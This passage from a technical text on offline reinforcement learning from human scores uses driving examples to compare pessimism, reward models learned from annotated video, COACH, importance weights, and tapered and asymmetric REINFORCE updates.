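A network gains little predictive accuracy from using the angle. Suppose half the frames show good driving in the centre, all scored 1. In the other half, near the edge, nine frames in ten score $-0.5$ and the tenth, a recovery, scores 0.8. A network that does not use the angle and predicts the average score for each kind of state already explains 86% of the variance. Everything the learner needs to choose an action is in the remaining 14%. The centre frames further weaken the link between angle and score, since they score the same whatever the angle. If the predictions barely depend on the angle, small errors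 determine which angle has the highest predicted score.

A low prediction error is therefore poor evidence that the network can drive. Subtracting each state's average score before training would remove the easy part of the problem, but this requires a good estimate of that average. In Beck's 2020 driving test, a similar network that predicted the size of the correction did far worse than every other method. He suspected that the feedback was too noisy or too scarce.

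### Why the highest prediction misleads

A network that does respond to the angle has another problem. Suppose that in one state, a well-recorded action has a true score of 0.6 and ten unrecorded actions all have true scores of 0. The network predicts the recorded action's score exactly. Its errors on the other ten are independent, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5.

The highest of the ten predictions averages 0.77. It beats the recorded action 71% of the time, so the learner's true average score is 0.18 when it could have been 0.6. Each prediction is unbiased, but choosing the maximum causes over-estimation because it favours the actions with the largest upward errors, which are usually unrecorded. A longer list of independent candidates makes this worse, though the effect is weaker in practice because neighbouring angles share much of their error.

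In ordinary offline reinforcement learning, an inflated value spreads because the algorithm uses it to compute the values of earlier states. Beck's network fits the critic's feedback directly, so an error at one image doesn't become a training target for another, though the learner still acts on the error.

### Pessimism

Pessimism, or treating poorly recorded actions as worse than their predictions, can counter over-estimation in several ways.

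A lower confidence bound subtracts a multiple of the model's uncertainty from each prediction. In the example, subtracting two standard deviations lowers the prediction for every unrecorded action by 1, and one of them then beats the recorded action less than 1% of the time.

A penalty can also depend on distance from the data. If scores in a state change by at most $L$ per degree, then an action $d$ degrees from one scored $f$ must score at least $f-Ld$. A learner that maximises this worst case always picks the best recorded action, as a strict filter would. This is sensible when the record contains a good action, but in a state where the only recorded action scored $-0.5$, the learner repeats the mistake because every other action might score even lower. On the outward part of a swerve, for example, the learner would steer the car towards the edge.

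The third option is to restrict the learner to actions near the data. In the batch-constrained method of Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), as Beck describes it, a generative model learns to propose actions like those in the record, and a learned value function picks among them. Using fewer proposals keeps the learner closer to the recorded behaviour. Suppose that in some state the demonstrator took the correct action, steering left, 20% of the time. Using one proposal amounts to behavioural cloning, while ten proposals include a left turn 89% of the time. But too many proposals gradually undo the restriction. If the generative model produces a nonsensical action once in a hundred proposals, ten proposals include one about 10% of the time and a hundred include one 63% of the time.

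Beck argued that his demonstrations shouldn't need such a restriction, because the driver had deliberately covered a wide range of states and actions. That holds only where the driver really tried several actions, and a swerve often contains just one. (Shifting the baseline of a policy gradient can have a similar cautious effect.)

### What pessimism guarantees

Let $f(s,a)$ be the true score, $\hat f(s,a)$ the prediction and $\Delta(s,a)$ a margin of error, so that $|\hat f-f|\le\Delta$ for every action. The pessimistic policy $\hat\pi$ maximises $\hat f-\Delta$. For any other policy $\pi$, in any state,

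$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[f] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat f-\Delta] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat f-\Delta] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[f]-2\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\Delta].$$

The first and last steps use the margin of error, and the middle one holds because $\hat\pi$ is the maximiser. So the learner scores nearly as well as any policy $\pi$ whose actions are well recorded, however badly the model predicts the actions that $\pi$ would never take. Without pessimism, the bound would also include the margin at the learner's own choice, which could be very large.

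Suppose the record has 20 examples of turning left in a state, and the critic's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. A margin of two standard errors is then 0.22, and if the true scores lie within their margins, the learner scores at most 0.45 less than a policy that always turns left. If nobody turned left in that state, the margin must cover the whole range of scores, which makes the bound useless.

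The bound concerns one state at a time. If the scores are $Q^*$, the performance difference lemma extends it to a whole drive:

$$V^*(s)-V^{\hat\pi}(s) \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}\gamma^t\,\Delta\big(s_t,a^*(s_t)\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big].$$

The average is over the states the learner visits, so the data has to cover the best action well in those states, not only in the ones a good driver passes through. If the data included next states, a method could lower the value of actions that lead to unfamiliar states. Without next states, pessimism can keep the learner near recorded actions but not near recorded states.

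The margins must also be right for actions nobody took, which is the hardest premise to satisfy. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several networks and measure how much they disagree. But they all learn from the same record, and if they all fail to use the steering angle, they'll agree and be wrong. The critic's systematic errors don't show up as disagreement either.

### Reward models from annotated video

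*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest real-robot test of learning from human scores. Annotators draw a curve under a video recording to show how close the robot is to finishing its task, and the team trains the robot on the result. One person can label hundreds of frames a minute. Annotators mostly agreed on which moments in a recording were better, but not on the scale of the scores, so the team trained a network to reproduce the ordering within each recording and to recognise success.

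They sketched 894 recordings for lifting a block and 1,201 for stacking one block on another. The network then labelled about 190 hours of stored robot movement, and the team trained policies on it offline. The table gives success rates on a real arm, each measured from ten starting positions.

| Task and training data | Familiar objects | Harder set-ups | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting, all data | 80% | 80% | 50% |
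| Lifting, without random movements | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| Lifting, lifting data only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Stacking, all data | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Stacking, without random movements | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Stacking, stacking data only | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Cabi and colleagues added no correction for learning from fixed data, so their results give Beck's argument some support. A learner can sometimes manage without pessimism if its data is varied enough, but their algorithm nearly always failed when it had data from only one task.

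The project didn't follow the ban on exploration, though. Early policies produced "delusions", undesired behaviours that the reward network rated highly. To find and fix these over-estimates, the team ran the robot, had people annotate the episodes where it went wrong, and trained again, usually two or three times. The sketches also rate situations instead of actions, so the algorithm must use the order of the frames to work out which action led to progress.

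A follow-up in simulation suggests that the choice of algorithm can make up for a poor reward model. In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) labelled each frame of 16 to 47 successful episodes as a success or a failure. They treated every frame of the unlabelled episodes as a failure, which is crudely pessimistic because some of those episodes had succeeded. Policies trained on the resulting rewards came close to those trained on the true ones. The simulator provided the labels, so they had none of a human annotator's noise.

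The team then compared two offline algorithms on four tasks with a learned reward. D4PG, which resembles the algorithm Cabi and colleagues used, adjusts its actions to maximise the predicted value, and it failed completely. CRR, a form of behavioural cloning weighted by a learned value function, got results close to those it got with true rewards. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that CRR does better because it uses the rewards only to estimate values and trains its actions with a loss similar to cloning. Errors in the reward can then change which recorded actions it copies, but they don't lead it towards actions that nobody took.

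## Policy gradients: from the learner's own actions to recorded ones

Policy-gradient methods use each score to change the policy directly, without a model of the critic. In their standard form, the learner acts, receives a score, and makes that action more or less likely. The ban on exploration rules this out, but the learner can still apply the same update to recorded actions. The effect of the update then depends on which steps of the original derivation still hold.

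### The gradient of expected reward

Let $J$ be the expected total reward of the policy $\pi_\theta$ from its starting state. Differentiating $V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$ with the product rule gives

$$\nabla V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)+\gamma\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla V^\pi(s')\big].$$

The last term contains the same derivative one step later. Substituting the formula into itself again and again leaves

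$$\nabla J=\sum_s d^\pi(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a),$$

where $d^\pi(s)$ is the discounted frequency with which the learner visits state $s$. Since $\nabla\pi=\pi\,\nabla\log\pi$, the gradient is also an average over the learner's own behaviour:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q^\pi(s,a)\,\nabla\log\pi(a|s)\big].$$

A learner can estimate this average by acting, without knowing how the environment works.

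Subtracting a baseline $v(s)$ from $Q^\pi$ doesn't change the policy gradient. The action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so $\sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\,v(s)=v(s)\,\nabla 1=0$. If the baseline is $V^\pi$, the advantage $A^\pi$ replaces $Q^\pi$.

### COACH

COACH puts the human score where the advantage would go:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\, f\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s),$$

with $\alpha$ as the learning rate. MacGlashan and colleagues show that this converges to a local optimum of expected reward on two premises. The states and actions must come from the learner's current policy, and the average score for an action must equal $Q^\pi$ minus some quantity that depends only on the state. Scores equal to $A^\pi$ satisfy the second premise. They also let the trainer ease off: as the learner settles on an action, that action's advantage shrinks to zero.

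For the robot in the comparison with TAMER, MacGlashan and colleagues added a correction for reaction time and an eligibility trace. The trace is a running sum of past gradients $\nabla\log\pi$ in which older decisions gradually fade, so one score changes the probabilities of several recent actions. The robot chose among five movements every 33 milliseconds, and the software matched each score to the decision six steps (about 0.2 seconds) earlier. For a score of $+1$ or $-1$, the software used a trace that loses half its strength in about 0.45 seconds. For a score of $+4$, it used one that takes almost four minutes to lose half its strength, which rewarded a long history of behaviour.

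The robot learned five behaviours, each in under two minutes. For three of them, such as following a ball, the trainer scored the behaviour directly. The other two built on earlier lessons. In one, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave it a $+4$. Afterwards the robot drove to the cylinder with no ball in sight. TAMER learned the first three behaviours but failed on the other two.

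This was more a demonstration than a test. One of the paper's authors did all the training, the team built the image features by hand, and the robot used a variant of the update that adjusts each action's preference directly. It still shows how quickly the method can work when the learner acts and a person responds.

### Which scores the trace can use

Shah and colleagues examined what happens when a trainer's scores aren't advantages. They analysed a variant, episodic COACH, whose trace doesn't fade and which multiplies the update at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$:

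$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\gamma^t f_t\sum_{k\le t}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_k|s_k).$$

Over a whole run, each action's gradient collects the scores of that action and of everything after it, with later scores discounted.

| Score | What an action collects on average | Episodic COACH | Original COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | $Q^\pi$ | Converges to a local optimum or saddle point | Can settle on a worse policy |
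| 1 if the action matches the trainer's target, otherwise 0 | The discounted number of matches from then on | Ends close to the target, under an extra assumption | Can settle on a worse policy |
| Advantage $A^\pi$ | $A^\pi$ alone | Converges to a local optimum or saddle point | Should converge, by MacGlashan and colleagues' argument |

Original COACH can choose the worse action because it leaves out the factor $\gamma^t$ and so behaves as if distant rewards counted in full. In Shah and colleagues' example, going left is worth about $4+10\gamma$ and going right is worth 10. Left is better only when $\gamma$ exceeds 0.6, but original COACH would choose it regardless.

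The extra assumption in the second row is that training ends near a policy that is optimal for the scores. This is a strong assumption because the gradient argument guarantees only a local optimum or saddle point.

In the last row, the trace is unnecessary on average, because the learner's later advantages average zero and only add noise to an action's total. A record of separate images has no order, so it can't support a trace. The missing order wouldn't matter if the scores were true advantages, but the update would need it if they were immediate rewards.

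### The same update on recorded actions

Under the ban, the actions come from the demonstrator. Keeping the update and changing only the source of the actions gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[f\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big],\qquad\text{the gradient of}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[f\log\pi_\theta(a|s)\big].$$

So the learner now maximises a weighted log-likelihood, in which bad actions have negative weights, rather than expected reward. For a Gaussian steering policy with a fixed spread, this objective is the negative of Beck and colleagues' scalar loss, apart from constants.

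Le Roux and colleagues split the objective in two:

$$\sum_{f\ge0}\mu\,f\log\pi\;-\;\sum_{f<0}\mu\,|f|\log\pi.$$

The first sum has an upper bound, but the second part has none, as with the scalar loss. In a test of this update, the language model Llama 3 8B wrote 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An automatic check scored each solution $+1$ or $-1$, and the model was then trained only on those solutions. Accuracy rose at first and later collapsed. By the end, most of the model's output didn't contain an answer in the required form.

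### Importance weights

Statistics has a standard correction for samples from the wrong source. The average score under the learner can be rewritten as

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]=\sum_a\mu(a|s)\,\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,f(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\mu(a|s)}\,f(s,a)\Big].$$

Multiplying each recorded example by the importance weight $\pi/\mu$ recovers the average over the learner's own actions. The weight also reduces a bad action's influence as the learner becomes less likely to choose it.

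When the demonstrator is human, the weight's denominator is unknown. A clone of the demonstrator could estimate it, but with only one recorded action per image, a flexible clone can assign every recorded action a probability near 1, which makes the weight approximately $\pi$.

Even a known denominator doesn't help if it is zero for actions the learner might take. Suppose the demonstrator always steers left in some state, and the learner steers left or right with equal probability. The weight for left is 0.5, so the estimate is half of left's score. Right contributes nothing, as if its score were zero. If left scored $-1$, the estimate is highest for policies that never steer left, whatever they do instead. Adding 2 to every score would make "always left" look best, although the order of the actions would stay the same.

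Variance is a further problem when each score covers a whole drive, because the weight is then a product of one ratio per step. Suppose the demonstrator goes straight 90% of the time and left 10%, and the learner goes straight 80% and left 20%. The average squared ratio is $0.8^2/0.9+0.2^2/0.1\approx1.11$ per step. Over 100 independent steps it is about 38,000, so roughly 38,000 recorded drives are as informative as one drive by the learner. Cao and colleagues give this "curse of horizon" as their reason for not pursuing importance weights in long problems.

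When the critic scores every action, one ratio per example is enough, and the product of ratios is no longer needed. But that ratio corrects only for the choice of action. The states still come from the demonstrator, whereas the policy gradient averages over $d^\pi$. Off-policy actor-critic, a 2012 method that pairs per-step ratios with a learned estimate of $Q^\pi$, has the same limitation. Cao and colleagues describe its update as approximating the gradient of an objective weighted by the demonstrator's states instead of the gradient of $J$.

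Weighting states by how often they were recorded partly helps with a scored drive full of swerves. A good learner would spend nearly all its time in the lane centre, so weighting by its own states would give recoveries almost no influence. But weighting by the recorded states gives no weight to states that only the learner reaches. Some methods estimate the ratio $d^\pi/d^\mu$ and reweight whole states by it. Estimating how often the learner would reach a state requires information about what follows each action, which separate scored images don't contain. Reweighting also can't add states that were never recorded.

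### Deterministic logs in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation faced the zero-probability problem early. A commercial system normally outputs only its most probable translation, so its logs hold one translation per sentence. Lawrence, Sokolov and Riezler (2017), in *Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback under Deterministic Logging*, trained on such logs anyway. With $\mu=1$ the weighted score is $\sum_i f_i\,\pi(a_i|s_i)$. If scores run from 0 to 1, this sum rises whenever any logged translation becomes more likely, including a poor one. One of their remedies was to divide by the total probability:

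$$F(\pi)=\frac{\sum_i f_i\,\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\sum_i\pi(a_i|s_i)},\qquad \nabla F=\frac{\sum_i \pi(a_i|s_i)\,(f_i-F)\,\nabla\log\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\sum_i\pi(a_i|s_i)}.$$

A translation now becomes more likely only if its score is above the current weighted average $F$, and it has less influence as its probability falls. In simulations, the methods improved BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, by up to 2 points.

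The ratio also has a loophole. Suppose a driving record has one frame scored 1 and a hundred frames from other states scored 0.6, and each of the hundred shows the best action its driver found. $F$ is highest when the learner stops imitating the actions in all hundred, because only the frame scored 1 then counts.

Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, used real feedback from the shopping site eBay instead of simulated scores. Users' five-star ratings of translations weren't reliable enough to produce a significant improvement, but signals from how people used a cross-language search tool did help. These users were untrained and casual, unlike a critic who works through an hour of video, but the result is a warning that methods tested only with computed scores may not work as well with human ones.

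### Fading the mistakes and keeping the successes

Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE, Le Roux and colleagues' method, meets Beck and colleagues' objection to importance weights by fading only the bad actions:

$$\sum_{f\ge0}\mu\,f\,\nabla\log\pi\;+\;\sum_{f<0}\mu\,\Big[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\Big]_0^1 f\,\nabla\log\pi,$$

where the bracket limits the ratio to between 0 and 1. A good action keeps its full weight even if the learner almost never takes it. A bad action that the learner takes a tenth as often as the demonstrator did has a tenth of its weight.

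Le Roux and colleagues prove that the corresponding objective has an upper bound if the weight on bad actions can fall to zero. Any fixed positive minimum weight, however small, removes the bound. For actions recorded from humans, $\mu$ needs a substitute. The bound holds even if the substitute is inaccurate, because a bad action's term can't rise above zero as long as the denominator is positive.

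In the first of the earlier steering examples, the record held a good action at 10 degrees right and a bad one at 20 degrees left with a score of $-0.5$, and the scalar loss settled at 40 degrees right. If the policy has a spread of 10 degrees and the bad action is weighted by the learner's probability density there relative to its peak, the prediction settles at 10.2 degrees right. With two bad actions scored $-0.6$ each, where the scalar loss had no minimum, it settles at 10.4 degrees right. A learner that starts to the left of the bad action still crosses it, because the good action's pull there is several times stronger than the bad action's largest possible push.

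A state where the only recorded action is bad remains a problem. The learner moves away from that action in whichever direction it already leaned, and the push falls to about 1% of full strength only after 30 degrees. When the learner chooses from a list of actions, the objective is equally high for every policy that avoids the bad one, so it doesn't favour any replacement.

If the policy were an exact table of probabilities, the bad examples wouldn't matter in any state that had a good action. In the state from the discussion of weighted cloning, half a metre right of centre, the demonstrator steers right 50% of the time (score $-0.8$), straight 30% (score $0.2$) and left 20% (score $1$). The tapered objective is highest at 23% straight and 77% left, the same probabilities that weighted cloning gives with the positive scores alone. Any further benefit from bad examples must come from how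 a network generalises between states.

In language models that benefit was substantial. Training on the correct solutions alone left accuracy well below that of the full method. Le Roux and colleagues also varied the balance by subtracting a baseline $c$ from the scores. If a fraction $p$ of examples score $+1$ and the rest $-1$, the good ones then carry a share

$$\tilde p=\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1+c)}$$

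of the total weight. Accuracy peaked when this share was around 10% to 20%, and fell markedly above 50%.

Ordinary importance weights did as well as tapered ones under the default settings, which tightly limited the size of each update. With that limit relaxed and 60% of the examples bad, training with ordinary weights damaged the model, raising the share of its solutions that were malformed from 12% to 31%. Training with tapered weights still improved the model.

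### A baseline below the average score

Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, drop the importance weights altogether and change only the baseline $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(f-V)\,\nabla\log\pi\big].$$

When the learner acts, a baseline has no effect on the average update. On recorded actions it changes the policy that training reaches. Let $V^\mu$ be the demonstrator's average score in a state. For a policy with one free logit per action, Arnal and colleagues prove that if $V<V^\mu$, training converges to

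$$\pi(a)=\frac{\big(\mu(a)\,(f(a)-V)-\tau\big)^+}{V^\mu-V},$$

where $(x)^+$ means $x$ if positive and zero otherwise, and $\tau$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. They also prove that this policy's average score is at least $V^\mu$. In the three-action state above, $V^\mu=-0.14$.

| Baseline | Right | Straight | Left | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-1$ | 11.6% | 41.9% | 46.5% | $0.46$ |
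| $-0.5$ | 0% | 37.5% | 62.5% | $0.70$ |
| $-0.2$ | 0% | 0% | 100% | $1.00$ |
| $0.1$ (above $V^\mu$) | 0% | 0% or 100% | 100% or 0% | Depends on the starting policy |

The first row is weighted cloning with the weight $1+f$. Raising the baseline sharpens the policy until, at $V^\mu$, the guarantee lapses.

A baseline close to $V^\mu$ is riskier than it looks in the table, because the formula multiplies each score by how often the demonstrator took the action. If the demonstrator recovers to the left only 5% of the time, goes straight 55% and steers right 40%, then $V^\mu=-0.16$. With a baseline of $-0.2$, the learner always goes straight and averages $0.2$. That beats the demonstrator, as expected, but the learner never takes the one action that scored 1.

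Arnal and colleagues saw the same effect in a simulated choice among 100 options with random rewards. No baseline raised the average reward above about 0.89, although the best option had a reward of 0.999. They then repeated training 40 times, each time generating the data with the policy from the previous round. Runs with a baseline at or above the average reward got stuck on a poor option, and runs with a baseline just below the average ended with lower rewards than runs with a baseline further below it.

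Training was less stable with language models. Arnal and colleagues trained Llama 8B on competition mathematics, using eight answers per problem and collecting new data from the current model every 250 steps. All seven runs with the baseline at the average score collapsed. Lowering the baseline by 0.1, with answers scored $-1$ or $+1$, made training more stable.

This appears to conflict with Le Roux and colleagues, who got their best results with mostly negative weight. Setting $c$ to the average score, $2p-1$, in their formula gives $\tilde p=\tfrac12$. Arnal and colleagues' condition therefore means that good examples must outweigh bad ones, just as the scalar loss needs a positive total score. The tapered method can use $\tilde p$ below one half because the influence of its bad examples fades.

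For scored driving, the guarantee is useful but has several limits. If the scores are the demonstrator's true advantages, any baseline below zero meets the condition in every state, so the learner drives at least as well as the demonstrator, as with weighted cloning.

Other scores have a different average in each state, so a baseline of zero is safe in the lane centre, where every action scores 1, but unsafe on the way out of a swerve. In a state with a single recorded action, the average is that action's own score, and any baseline below it makes the learner copy the action, however bad it is. The improvement guarantee then holds only trivially, because the learner is repeating what was recorded.

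It also fails when the steering policy is Gaussian. Suppose the good action, 10 degrees right, scores $1$ and the bad one, 20 degrees left, scores $-0.5$. A baseline of zero is below the average score of $0.25$, but the learner still ends up steering 40 degrees right. Dividing the steering range into bins, with a logit for each, would restore the form that the theorem covers.

### When the best policy stays put

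Arnal and colleagues' guarantee compares the learner with the demonstrator. Cao and colleagues study a different property, which they call consistency: a learner that already has the best policy should keep it. Their updates have the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\Big[\omega(\tau)\,\big(R(\tau)-b\big)\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla\log\pi(a_h|s_h)\Big],$$

where $\tau$ is now a run of $H$ steps, $R(\tau)$ its total reward, $\omega$ a weight for the whole run and $b$ a baseline that depends on the starting state.

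They prove that, without further changes, consistency requires $\omega$ at the best policy $\pi^*$ to be proportional to $\prod_h \pi^*(a_h|s_h)/\mu(a_h|s_h)$ on every recorded run whose reward differs from $b$. These are the importance weights again, with their exploding variance. Arnal and colleagues' update doesn't use these weights and isn't consistent in general. In the second row of the table above, a learner that always steered left would drift back towards a policy that goes straight 37.5% of the time.

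The alternative is to penalise departures from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, replacing the reward by

$$R_\beta(\tau)=R(\tau)-\beta\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi(a_h|s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h|s_h)}.$$

No weights are then necessary, provided that $b$ equals the best achievable average of $R_\beta$.

An example with one state shows why. It uses the same three actions, a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third, and $\beta=0.5$. The policy that maximises the penalised score is $\pi^*(a)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{f(a)/\beta}$.

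| Action | Score $f$ | $\pi^*$ | $f-\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | $-0.8$ | 2.2% | $0.55$ |
| Straight | $0.2$ | 16.4% | $0.55$ |
| Left | $1.0$ | 81.4% | $0.55$ |

The penalised score is the same for every action. Subtracting a baseline of 0.55 leaves zero each time, so no example moves the learner, however often the demonstrator took each action. The unknown $\mu$ has dropped out. (The "best" policy here still steers towards the edge 2.2% of the time, because the reference does so often. A smaller $\beta$ or a better reference reduces this.)

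Nobody knows the right baseline in advance, so Cao and colleagues use the average penalised reward of several recorded runs from the same starting state. At the best policy, this average equals the right baseline. The update is then equivalent to minimising the variance of $R_\beta$ among those runs.

Their guarantee for this method is

$$J_\beta(\pi^*)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;(H+B)\sqrt{\frac{(1+C)\,\log(|\Pi|/\zeta)}{n}}.$$

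Here $J_\beta$ is the average penalised reward, $\hat\pi$ the learned policy, $n$ the number of starting states and $|\Pi|$ the number of candidate policies. $B$ is a limit on the size of the penalty, and $\zeta$ is the chance that the bound fails. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. $C$ measures coverage by the $\chi^2$-divergence, which is the average squared ratio of the two policies' visits, minus one, summed over the steps. $C$ takes the worst value over all candidate policies, and this is the requirement that no careful driver can meet.

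### Pessimism from a lower baseline

Lowering the group average by a constant $\delta$ relaxes that requirement. The change adds $\delta$ times the gradient of ordinary behavioural cloning to the update. Cao and colleagues show that the result is equivalent to a game in which an opponent picks the least favourable rewards that still fit the data, and the learner does as well as it can against them. In other words, the shift acts as pessimism. For any policy $\pi$ within the limit on the penalty, the bound becomes

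$$J_\beta(\pi)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\Big(\sum_{h=1}^{H}\chi^2\big(d_h^{\pi}\,\|\,d_h^{\mu}\big)+(H+B)^2\log\frac{N}{\zeta}\Big)\frac{1}{\sqrt n},$$

where $N$ measures the size of the policy class. Only the coverage of $\pi$ itself appears, so the learner competes with any policy that the record covers well. Cao and colleagues keep the name Asymmetric REINFORCE for this update, but their proof depends on the penalty towards the reference, which Arnal and colleagues left out of their main analysis.

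The test of this prediction used a small decision tree with six steps and two actions per step, one worth $+1$ and the other $-1$. The recorded behaviour took the better action 97% of the time, and each dataset held 128 groups of eight runs. Regret is the shortfall from the best penalised reward.

| Shift $\delta$ | Median regret | Steps per run with a never-recorded action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.37 | 0.85 |
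| 0.0039 | 0.0027 | 0.0033 |
| 0.0387 (from the theory) | 0.00024 | 0.00028 |
| 0.309 | 0.0041 | 0.00003 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.057 | 0 |

With no shift, the learner can move probability to unrecorded actions without changing its loss. More data of the same kind didn't help. When the worse action appeared only once in a thousand steps, regret with no shift stayed near 1.5 even with a million groups. A small shift makes the loss lower when probability stays on recorded actions.

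The shift can't make up for poor coverage. In another test, the recorded behaviour took the worse action 1% of the time, while a strong pull towards the reference made the target policy take it 22% of the time. Regret was 0.77 with the shift and 0.78 without it.

### What carries over to a human driver

Cao and colleagues assume that an action fully determines the next state. This is true of text, but not of a car driving in wind and traffic. When transitions are random, the penalised reward varies between runs, and the best policy is generally no longer a stationary point.

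A critic who scores single actions avoids this problem, because each scored frame can count as a complete one-step run with no transition inside it. This also removes the products of ratios and most of the difficulty with a technical condition in the pessimism theorem, which requires blends of two candidate policies to be candidates too. However, the score has to include the action's long-run consequences, as $Q^*$ and $A^\mu$ do, and a guarantee about scores on recorded states doesn't cover states that only the learner reaches.

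The group average is harder to transfer because each camera image comes with only one action, whereas a language model can write eight answers to one question. With one action, the group average equals that action's own penalised score, so the difference is zero and the record contributes nothing to the update. Adding the shift $\delta$ leaves only the cloning term. Real groups would require the demonstrator to return to the same situation and act differently, which is easy in a simulator but at best approximate on a road. A second network could estimate each state's average, as in weighted cloning, but its errors would enter every update, and these theorems don't cover them.

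Such a baseline would still be useful with human scores, because it cancels anything that depends only on the state. This would include a critic's general leniency, or a consistent habit of marking the car down for being near the edge. The baseline would not remove errors that depend on the action, such as the jump in the Backseat Driver rule and scores that arrive a moment late. The language-model experiments avoided such errors by checking answers automatically.

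Those models also started training as copies of the source of their data, so every importance weight began at 1. A driving network could start the same way if it first cloned the whole record and then used a frozen copy of the clone in place of $\mu$. The tapered update would then begin at full strength on every bad action and fade from there. Its ceiling would hold for human data as it does for text, since the proof doesn't involve transitions or groups. The experiments behind the tapered and lowered-baseline updates used language models, simulated choices and a decision tree, so whether the tapered update would also improve the driving is untested.

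Each method also has a setting that somebody must choose without letting the learner drive. Cao and colleagues' formula, $\delta=(m-1)/(2m\sqrt n)$ for groups of $m$ runs, needs only the size of the dataset, although somebody must still choose $\beta$ and the reference policy. Arnal and colleagues' shift of 0.1 and Le Roux and colleagues' share of 10% to 20% came from comparing trained models on test problems, which for a car would mean letting the trained models drive.
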